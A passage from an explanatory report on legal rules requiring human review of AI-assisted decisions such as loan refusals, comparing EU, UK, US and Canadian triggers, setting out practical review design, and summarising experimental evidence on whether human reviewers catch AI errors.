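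California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is more precise. It binds health plans and insurers, and bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

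An equivalent rule for loans would require a trained credit officer to examine the application and supporting documents before refusing it. The ten-second refusal would break this rule because the clerk is not a credit officer and did not open the file. A lender could still give its credit officers too many files, just as an insurer could overload its physicians, but it could no longer let untrained staff refuse applications.

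### The ten-second refusal under each rule

The table assumes that each rule applies to the lender, although Canada's binds only federal departments and the health insurance law binds only insurers.

| Trigger | Effect of the clerk's click | What the lender owes | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated (GDPR) | Decision probably still automated, but open to argument | An exception to the ban, and safeguards | Make the clerk's role look more substantial |
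| No "meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Decision still automated | Information, a hearing, and human intervention on request | Have someone assess the file, or persuade ministers to accept less |
| "Substantially replaces" (California) | Decision still automated, though much loan data is exempt | Risk assessment, notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Have someone analyse the output and other information |
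| "Substantial factor" (Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed) | None, because the score could alter the outcome | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessment, notice and appeal | Show that the score could not alter the outcome |
| "Materially influences" (Colorado from 2027) | None, because the draft rules presume influence | Notice, explanation, correction, and human review on request | Decide before seeing the score, or use a documented cut-off |
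| A human must decide (Canada) | Arguably complies | A human decision | Have the clerk click |
| A qualified human must decide (health insurance) | Breach | A decision by a qualified person who considers the case | Overload the qualified person |

On a fair reading, almost all of these rules still apply when the lender uses the clerk. They differ more in whether anyone would find out that the decision was automated. Under the EU, UK and California triggers, a lender that thinks its clerk is enough to avoid the rule has no reason to tell applicants this. In Colorado, the lender must give notice before using the model, with or without a clerk.

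Credit applicants in Colorado may still learn little about the human involvement in a refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published in August, would require most refusal notices to describe the role of any human reviewer. But a creditor that sends the notice required by federal credit law would need to add only information about the technology and the applicant's rights, so its letter could omit that the human involvement lasted ten seconds.

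### What narrow and broad triggers cost

Civil society groups and other critics of California's final wording warned that it would exempt systems with minimal human involvement. *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's summary of the comments, includes the argument that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Some commenters asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority.

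The agency replied that businesses could not "self-certify" their way out, and that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. This interpretation is sensible and should rule out a clerk who spends ten seconds on each output. But a compliance manager reading the regulation might never see the reply in the appendix. Adding the word "time" to the regulation would have been simpler. The agency's reply also depends on enforcement, which is difficult when businesses that wrongly conclude they aren't covered send no notices.

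Some businesses, by contrast, argued that even "substantially replace" was too broad and that the rules should cover only fully automated systems. Others worried that the rules would cover ordinary hiring platforms, employee performance software and recruiters' keyword searches. They also objected that a reviewer could not realistically examine all "relevant" information. The agency answered that the rule doesn't require this.

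The concern about ordinary software applies more strongly to a rule triggered by influence, because almost any program can influence a decision. Colorado addresses this by excluding specific technologies. The Senate's text names fourteen, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. Each exclusion reduces costs for businesses but also creates room for legal disputes.

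Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado should narrow its presumption of material influence. He also asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind later enforcement. His request for more time is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only weeks or days before the duties begin. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have urged the state to strengthen the rules instead.

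The amount of work a broad trigger creates depends mostly on what the rule then requires. If one in ten of the lender's refused applicants asks for a review under Colorado's law, and each review takes ten minutes, the lender needs 50 hours a month, compared with 500 if it reviewed every refusal. Colorado's law therefore covers many decisions with little review time, but most errors remain if few applicants ask.

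A drafter can use different triggers for different duties. A broad trigger suits notice and explanation, which cost little per applicant and let people learn that software affected their case. A presumption like Colorado's makes the organisation prove that its staff exercised independent judgment, which is fair because only the organisation has the records. A requirement that a qualified person decide should cover a shorter list of serious decisions, because it means paying for all 500 hours.

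For the lender, such a requirement might read: "Only a trained credit officer with authority to grant the loan may refuse it, after taking the time needed to examine and assess the application and supporting documents." The clause doesn't mention AI, so the lender can't avoid it by disputing how much the model contributed. It also allows the 7,000 approvals to stay automatic.

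## Designing a human review

Regulators have published criteria for a meaningful review, but they leave most practical choices to the organisation. For example, a lender that must have a trained credit officer examine each refusal must still decide what information the officer sees, how many files the officer receives each day, and what happens when the officer disagrees with the model.

### What the official criteria have in common

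The EU's data protection authorities set out their criteria for human review in guidelines known as WP251, finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count as a reviewer. A similar standard applies when a person asks for human intervention after an automated decision. The reviewer should then thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the 2017 draft.

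The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets out five criteria for human review in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March. Reviewers should assess the decision early enough to affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take account of the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects all of this for every decision about a person, and tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Staff who only designed the model or typed in the application do not count as reviewers.

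The draft guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that final guidance was due that summer and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance stays available until the new version is final.

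California's definition of human involvement, as described in the National Law Review, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and to have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to protect people from harm. The EU guidelines, the ICO's draft and California's definition do not list intentions as a criterion. Yet a loan officer with authority, training and plenty of time could confirm every refusal because their bonus depends on avoiding bad loans.

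All four sets of criteria require a reviewer who has the power to change the outcome, has enough competence and information to know when to change it, and gives the case real consideration. None specifies how many minutes a review should take. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, explains that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. The authority has since published its guidelines, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The EDPS's 2026 checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift but gives no figure.

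The regulators have a good reason for this, since a salaried employee's payslip takes less time to check than a small business's accounts. But the lender then has to choose its own figure, and it has a financial interest in choosing a low one.

### Which decisions to review

The lender could review all its decisions, all its refusals, some of its refusals, or only the refusals that applicants challenge. The table is based on three assumptions: each file takes ten minutes, the reviewer corrects every mistake they see, and, as before, 120 of the 300 wrong refusals are among the 600 borderline ones.

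| Files reviewed each month | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 1,667 | 300 |
| All 3,000 refusals | 500 | 300 |
| The 600 borderline refusals | 100 | 120 |
| A random 300 refusals | 50 | About 30 |
| Appeals from a typical one in ten refused applicants | 50 | About 30 |

Reviewing every decision makes sense if the rule covers approvals, as Indonesia's clause does when read literally. Otherwise, the lender could check a sample of approvals for unaffordable loans.

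Reviewing only refusals puts the effort where applicants have most to lose. Employers that use automated recruitment tools often do the reverse, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. In one case, a manager could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager gave other candidates more attention. Most of the employers had thought their tools only supported human decisions. A lender could make the same mistake by telling officers to review every file but letting them choose where to spend their time.

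A random sample is a good way to measure how well the model works. If the lender finds 30 mistakes in 300 randomly chosen refusals, it can estimate that roughly 7% to 13% of all its refusals are wrong. But the sample helps few applicants, because about 270 wrong refusals still stand. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions take effect and can miss errors that affect particular groups. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. At the example lender, a reviewer would find twice as many mistakes in the 600 borderline files as in 600 random ones.

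Reviewing a sample of decisions does not make the unreviewed ones human decisions. The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases are never checked. In California, some commenters wanted rules that would require reviewers only to be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", not to review every result. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the suggestion.

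Reviewing decisions only on appeal also saves reviewers' time, and applicants can supply facts the lender never had, such as a period of parental leave. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* explains that in California, where a human appeal can replace the opt-out, the appeal reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output and have the authority to change the decision. But most refused applicants may never appeal, and new evidence takes time to read. At twenty minutes each, 300 appeals would take 100 hours. An appeal is more useful as a second chance after a proper review than as the only review.

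The lender can review some loans more closely than others. It could review every refusal of a mortgage or business loan and a sample of refusals for smaller loans, and let everyone appeal. The refusals for smaller loans would still be solely automated, so the lender would need to qualify for an exception under the GDPR or, in the UK, provide the required safeguards.

### Before or after the AI's output

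People tend to anchor on what they see first. An officer who opens a file marked "refuse" may read the payslips looking for the problem, and will probably find something. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of the label "potential fraudster", which can influence how the reviewer reads everything afterwards.

One remedy is to have officers judge the case first. The officer reads the file, records "grant" or "refuse" with the main reason, and only then opens the model's output. An officer who changes their mind records why. The EDPS notes that some radiology workflows already encourage doctors to make an initial judgement. The lender could also use these records to see how often the model changes an officer's mind, and under one version of Colorado's draft rules, a decision made this way could fall outside the law's scope.

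Showing the officer the model's output first is faster, and it can draw attention to something the officer might miss, such as two documents that give different incomes. People also sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and an officer who has already written "grant" may be reluctant to accept a good reason to refuse. These reasons matter most when a decision is urgent or the model is much better than the staff. A loan refusal can usually wait ten minutes, so having the officer judge first seems the better default for the lender.

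Hiding the output achieves little, though, if officers receive only refusals, because they know what the model recommended before they open the file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding some randomly chosen people to the queue whom the algorithm did not select. If the lender mixed 1,000 approved applications with its 3,000 refusals, officers could no longer be certain of the recommendation, but the extra files would take 167 hours a month. An officer who refused everyone would still agree with the model 75% of the time. Using a mixed queue on only one day a month would take less time and would let the lender check how officers decide when they don't know the model's recommendation.

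### What to put on the screen

A score is the quickest output to read and the easiest to defer to. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a recruiter who interviews a candidate and concludes that they lack leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The recruiter's impression is harder to explain than the number, but it may be better founded. Colour can have a similar effect, since a red score suggests that something is wrong before the reviewer has looked at the case.

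The EDPS recommends showing how confident the system is in each output. This could help an officer decide which files need more time, as long as the confidence figure is reliable. If software misreads a payslip and the model is then highly confident in its refusal, the officer would have less reason to check the file and find the mistake.

Reasons are more useful than a score because the officer can check them against the documents. But the EDPS warns that explanations tend to clarify routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond what the model can handle. A simple, plausible explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong output. The EDPS reports that many scholars therefore prefer models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. An officer can follow a decision tree step by step, whereas an explanation of a more complex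 model may leave out the step that went wrong.

Officers also need access to the documents, and sometimes to the applicant, to find facts that the model did not have. In the Dutch Data Protection Authority's examples, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and a warehouse worker clocks in late because of a dentist's appointment. The lender's officers should be able to correct a figure, request a document or phone the applicant. They need guidance on when to do so, because people may find further questions intrusive. However, the EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data from officers when the review does not require it.

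For a loan refusal, a sensible screen would first show the officer the application and documents. After the officer records an initial opinion, it would show the model's main reasons next to the evidence for each, and then the score. The lender should also shuffle the files, because if the lowest scores always come first, officers will reach the borderline cases when they are most tired.

### Who reviews, and under what pressure

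A reviewer should be able to decide the case without the model. A call centre worker who has never assessed a loan could not do this, however well they know the software. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests asking whether reviewers also know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and how its output would change if certain facts changed. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, a credit officer can work with a colleague who understands the model, which the authority calls a "team in the loop".

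Training should include cases that the system got wrong. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias, so the lender could begin with payslips that its own system has misread. It should repeat the training after each major update, because the new version may make different mistakes. The law may also require such training. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that an Austrian court required an organisation to train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

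Training will not help much if the job rewards agreeing with the model. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to that officer. But if the officer confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant goes away and the lender never learns of the mistake. An officer who wants to keep the job will therefore confirm even refusals that look doubtful.

The lender can reduce this pressure by judging officers on the quality of their reasons and by checking confirmed refusals as carefully as overrides. It should also avoid giving reviewers sales or default targets. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. This instruction defeats the purpose of the review, even if the reviewers formally have full authority.

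Daily targets are a subtler problem. At ten minutes a file, an officer who reviews for six hours a day can read 36 files. A maximum of 36 protects those ten minutes, but with a minimum of 36, an officer who has finished only 20 files by mid-afternoon has to rush the rest. The EDPS recommends a maximum and says reviewers should have no other tasks while reviewing. It also suggests rotating staff between tasks so that review does not become a habit, and giving them breaks from especially serious or distressing decisions.

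### Recording and escalating disagreement

If an officer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to override it, the software makes agreement the easier choice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. The lender could therefore require the same short note in both cases, citing the document the officer relied on.

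Recording overrides can discourage them. Employment advisers in Poland received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change, and the Dutch authority reports that they rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. The lender still needs records to show that its reviews are real and to find faults in the model. It should record confirmations in as much detail as overrides, so that officers who disagree with the model do not stand out. It should also tell staff how managers will use the information.

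For the most serious decisions, a second officer could review the file. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. The second officer can either see the first decision and check its reasoning, or review the file without seeing that decision and give an independent view. A second review of all 3,000 refusals would add 500 hours a month. If 300 of them concern mortgages, a second review of only those would add 50 hours.

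The lender should not require a second signature only for overrides. The second officer could then refuse any applicant whom the first wants to approve, but would not review applicants whom the first wrongly refuses. It would also make overriding slower than confirming.

Officers will sometimes disagree with each other or with a high-confidence model output. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker, with escalation to senior management where necessary. The lender could have a senior credit officer make the final decision within two working days, and send no refusal letter until that decision is made. Without a rule for unresolved cases, the model's refusal might take effect by default.

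Escalation should also cover faults that affect many people. If officers correct 40 misread payslips in a month, the lender needs to fix the software and recheck earlier refusals. The EDPS recommends that staff be able to pause the whole system when they suspect such a problem, without risking reprisals.

### Four reviewers or less than half of one

Three full-time employees could cover the 500 hours of ten-minute reviews only if they spent all their paid hours reading files. Each could more realistically review for 125 hours a month, or about six hours on each of 21 working days, and spend the rest on breaks, training and meetings. The lender then needs four reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. At one minute per file, the work takes 50 hours, less than half of one reviewer's time.

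If an hour of review costs the lender €40, ten-minute reviews cost €20,000 a month and one-minute reviews cost €2,000. The lender also earns money when a review corrects a wrong refusal, because it keeps a customer it would have lost. Suppose it earns €200 on each of these loans, and that officers catch half of the 300 mistakes when they have ten minutes and a fifth when they have one. The costs, earnings and catch rates are all invented.

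The ten-minute review recovers 150 loans worth €30,000, and the one-minute review recovers 60 loans worth €12,000. Both leave the lender €10,000 after costs, but with the shorter review 90 more people a month are refused a loan they should have received. If the lender earned any less on each loan, the one-minute review would be more profitable.

The longer review is also likely to look worse in the accounts than it is. The €20,000 appears in the budget every month, but the profit from recovered loans arrives later and is hard to attribute to the reviewers, so a manager under pressure to save money can see the cost much more easily than the benefit.

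Review time can also shrink without anyone deciding to rubber-stamp the model's decisions. Suppose applications rise and the model refuses 3,600 people a month. The same four reviewers have 8 minutes and 20 seconds for each file. One leaves and the lender does not fill the post, leaving 6 minutes and 15 seconds. The other three then start spending half their time on customer calls, and each file gets just over three minutes. The reviewers will probably find fewer mistakes, and a manager who looks only at the falling number of overrides may conclude that the model has improved and needs less review.

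Ten minutes per file is an average. If 2,400 of the refusals take five minutes each and the other 600 take half an hour, the total is still 500 hours. A strict ten-minute limit would give simple cases more time than they need and cut short the reviews of self-employed applicants or people with several incomes. The lender should therefore set a time budget for the whole queue and let officers divide it between files. It can set this budget by having officers work through realistic files before the system goes live, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends, and by timing them again when the model or the mix of applicants changes.

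A lender that can afford only one reviewer has 125 hours of review time a month, or two and a half minutes for each of the 3,000 refusals. The reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on each of 750 files, including all 600 borderline refusals. Where the law allows, the lender could openly automate the rest and offer those applicants an appeal. This is a better use of the money than a quick look at every file, which might correct few mistakes and could lead the lender to tell applicants that a person had made the decision.

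The lender needs a rule for busy months, whichever files it reviews. If there are more refusals than the reviewers can handle, the extra ones should wait until someone has time to read them. Waiting also harms applicants, who may need to look for a loan elsewhere, so the lender should train extra credit officers in advance and call on them when the queue grows.

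## Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

A loan officer with ten minutes, a good screen and full authority can still confirm a wrong refusal. The catch rates in the staffing example, a half with ten minutes per file and a fifth with one minute, are invented. Researchers have run hundreds of controlled experiments on people who work with AI, but most measure the overall accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy is related to the catch rate, but one can rise while the other falls.

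### When a person and an AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

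On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23, a small one. A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If the law already requires a lender to have a person decide, the AI helps that person on average. A lender that adds reviewers to an automatic process can be much less certain that they will improve on the AI.

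How well people and AI perform together depends heavily on which is better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. One group of researchers got very different results across several tasks, even though they used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
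|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the table. The participants knew birds well enough to correct many of the AI's errors. With hotel reviews, they did little better than guessing, and they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

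At the example lender, competent officers with the full file and enough time should be more accurate than the model. Without the file or the time, they may lose this advantage. An officer with 96 seconds per refusal could easily make the lender's decisions less accurate overall.

But reviewers can catch many of a model's mistakes even when they lower overall accuracy. Suppose officers correct 150 of the model's 300 wrong refusals but also approve 200 applicants whom it was right to refuse. They catch 50% of the wrong refusals, yet the total number of mistakes rises from 300 to 350. A typical experiment would count this as a failure, although it is a success for the 150 people who now have a loan they should have had, and the lender bears most of the cost of the 200 bad loans. The meta-analysis therefore can't show that reviewers fail to catch mistakes, but it does show that organisations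 should count the mistakes reviewers add as well as the ones they remove.

### Professionals with fair and biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people who make such decisions for a living would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for the experiment in the summer of 2023.

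The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the hiring task, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan worth about €4, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums or repaid more.

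About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant. The researchers also told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

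The professionals followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Neither the warning nor the explanation on the screen prevented this, which is a bad sign for providers who hope to satisfy the EU AI Act just by displaying a warning about automation bias.

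Yet the professionals did not defer much to the AI. Even when its grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Advice that people often ignore can still cause discrimination if it always favors the same group.

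The participants' incentives may explain part of the result. In the researchers' tests, the generic lending AI was right in about 92% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair one, so a professional paid according to repayments had a reason to prefer the generic one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants talked about similar pressures at work. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

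The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the experiment "overturns" the assumption that human oversight automatically counteracts AI bias. That is a little strong for one experiment with small payments and no real applicants, though the assumption was never very plausible. The report's main recommendation is to monitor the joint results of people and AI instead of only testing the AI, which makes sense even without that conclusion.

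### Following the AI when it fits a stereotype

People may also accept advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues cite, ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

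In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The pattern may not hold for trained officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They ran this study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

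*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, found a related tendency among Dutch police officers. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This helps when the AI makes a mistake that looks wrong to an experienced officer, but when a recommendation reflects a prejudice the officer shares, the officer has no reason to look further.

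A lender that looks only at its overall catch rate could miss that officers correct a smaller share of the AI's mistakes for some groups of applicants. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 300 applicants, 100 of them from a district that officers distrust. If officers catch 30 of those 100 mistakes and 120 of the other 200, the overall catch rate is 50%, but it is 30% for the distrusted district and 60% for everyone else.

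### Less effort with a better AI

An AI's accuracy can affect how hard people look for its mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and they knew which accuracy to expect. They could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

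A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's theory shows why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0, checking an application takes effort that the recruiter values at 0.2, and checking always reveals the right answer. A recruiter who checks gains 0.8. Following an AI that is right 75% of the time is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter checks and every decision is correct. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and 15% of decisions are wrong.

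The recruiters behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one, and those with the perfect AI did best, although they sometimes overruled it.

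The benefit of the less accurate AI came almost entirely from experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves and improve on its advice. The same habit made them do worse than less experienced colleagues when the AI was perfect. Experience therefore helps most when the AI makes a fair number of mistakes that a person can recognise.

A more accurate model can still leave fewer uncorrected mistakes, even if officers review its decisions less carefully. Suppose a new model makes 150 wrong refusals a month instead of 300, but officers pay less attention and their catch rate falls from 50% to 20%. Uncorrected mistakes would fall from 150 to 120. If officers stopped checking altogether, all 150 would remain and applicants would be no better off than before. A lender that upgrades its model should expect less careful reviews unless it gives officers another reason to look closely.

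The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took even a little extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The first finding supports the advice to make confirming a refusal as much work as overriding it.

Time pressure also increased the influence of AI advice on final judgments in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on assessments of medical samples. Participants who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less, but the researchers point out that experienced people may also ignore good advice. Reliance on the AI rose with participants' confidence in their decisions. A reviewer who feels sure may simply have agreed with the AI, so a lender shouldn't treat confidence as evidence of a careful review.

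### Language models

Many of these experiments used older kinds of AI that produce a score or a label. Language models can discuss a case and give reasons in ordinary prose, which might make them more helpful to reviewers or more persuasive when they are wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. The results are similar to those of the earlier meta-analysis, though the two share almost no studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each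 stage of the automated work, so some errors may remain.

More capable AI does not appear to have solved the problem of combining it with human judgment. The gap of 0.35 is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different, so it is too early to conclude that people now add less.

Several trials with doctors had similar results, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, were not significantly better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial a year later, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses,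 but the doctors and the AI together were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

These trials mostly measure whether AI helps doctors, not whether doctors catch its errors. Another experiment summarised in *AI Consilium* comes closer to testing the second. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of patients along with advice from a systematically biased AI, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Biased advice can therefore mislead a doctor who would have been right without it. For a rule that relies on human review, this is more worrying than a failure to improve on good advice.

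GPT-4 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. As models improve, AI will outperform reviewers more often, at least on tasks where everything relevant is in the file. A loan officer can still get information that isn't in the file by phoning the applicant, which no reviewer in these experiments could do.

### Judging first, explanations and training

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output has reasonably good support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that this reduces over-reliance. But reducing reliance does not always improve decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

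A variation on this idea is to show advice only when it is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first made their own prediction, and software then controlled whether they saw an algorithm's assessment. They predicted more accurately than people who always saw the advice, and responded more strongly to the advice they saw. People who always saw it often failed to notice when it was especially useful.

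The lender would find this hard to copy, because the software has to identify when the model is likely to be wrong, and the model's own confidence may not reveal this. The same experiment also raised the concern that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may start to imitate it. After a year, an officer who writes down an opinion before opening the score might therefore be writing down what the model would have said.

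The evidence on explanations is more mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and pictures showing the basis for the AI's advice did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from its bias. In *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, the advantage of people with AI over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. That analysis is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the results.

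Part of the disagreement may come from what the explanations let people check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the whole task. At the lender, an officer can check "monthly income of €1,900, from the March payslip" by opening the payslip, and will see at once if the figure was misread. The officer has little way to check "spending pattern associated with higher risk".

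Training and practice have not reliably helped reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practiced on eight applications with AI advice and learned after each one whether they had been right. Those with the 85%-accurate AI still put in less effort, and knowing its accuracy may have encouraged them to do so.

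The research the EDPS cites in favour of training on a system's failures is more encouraging, but a lender should still test officers some months later before assuming the training worked.

Making reviewers answer for their decisions may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Reviewers would need to answer for confirming the AI's recommendations as well as for overriding them.

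### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a much larger study, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Swedish researchers randomly assigned women who attended breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI first estimated each scan's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk scans, with the AI's findings to help them. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872 (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post).

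Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come from flagging more healthy women. The main aim was to check that AI did not lead to more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one), and it did not.

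This is far stronger evidence than most laboratory studies can offer, because the patients were real, the radiologists were doing their normal jobs, and later diagnoses showed many of the mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts the evidence of benefit as strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

However, the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. With as few false alarms, the AI alone might have found 75% of cancers, in which case the radiologists greatly improved on it, or 85%, in which case they made the results worse. The published comparison would be the same either way. The overall results also don't show how often a radiologist corrected the AI.

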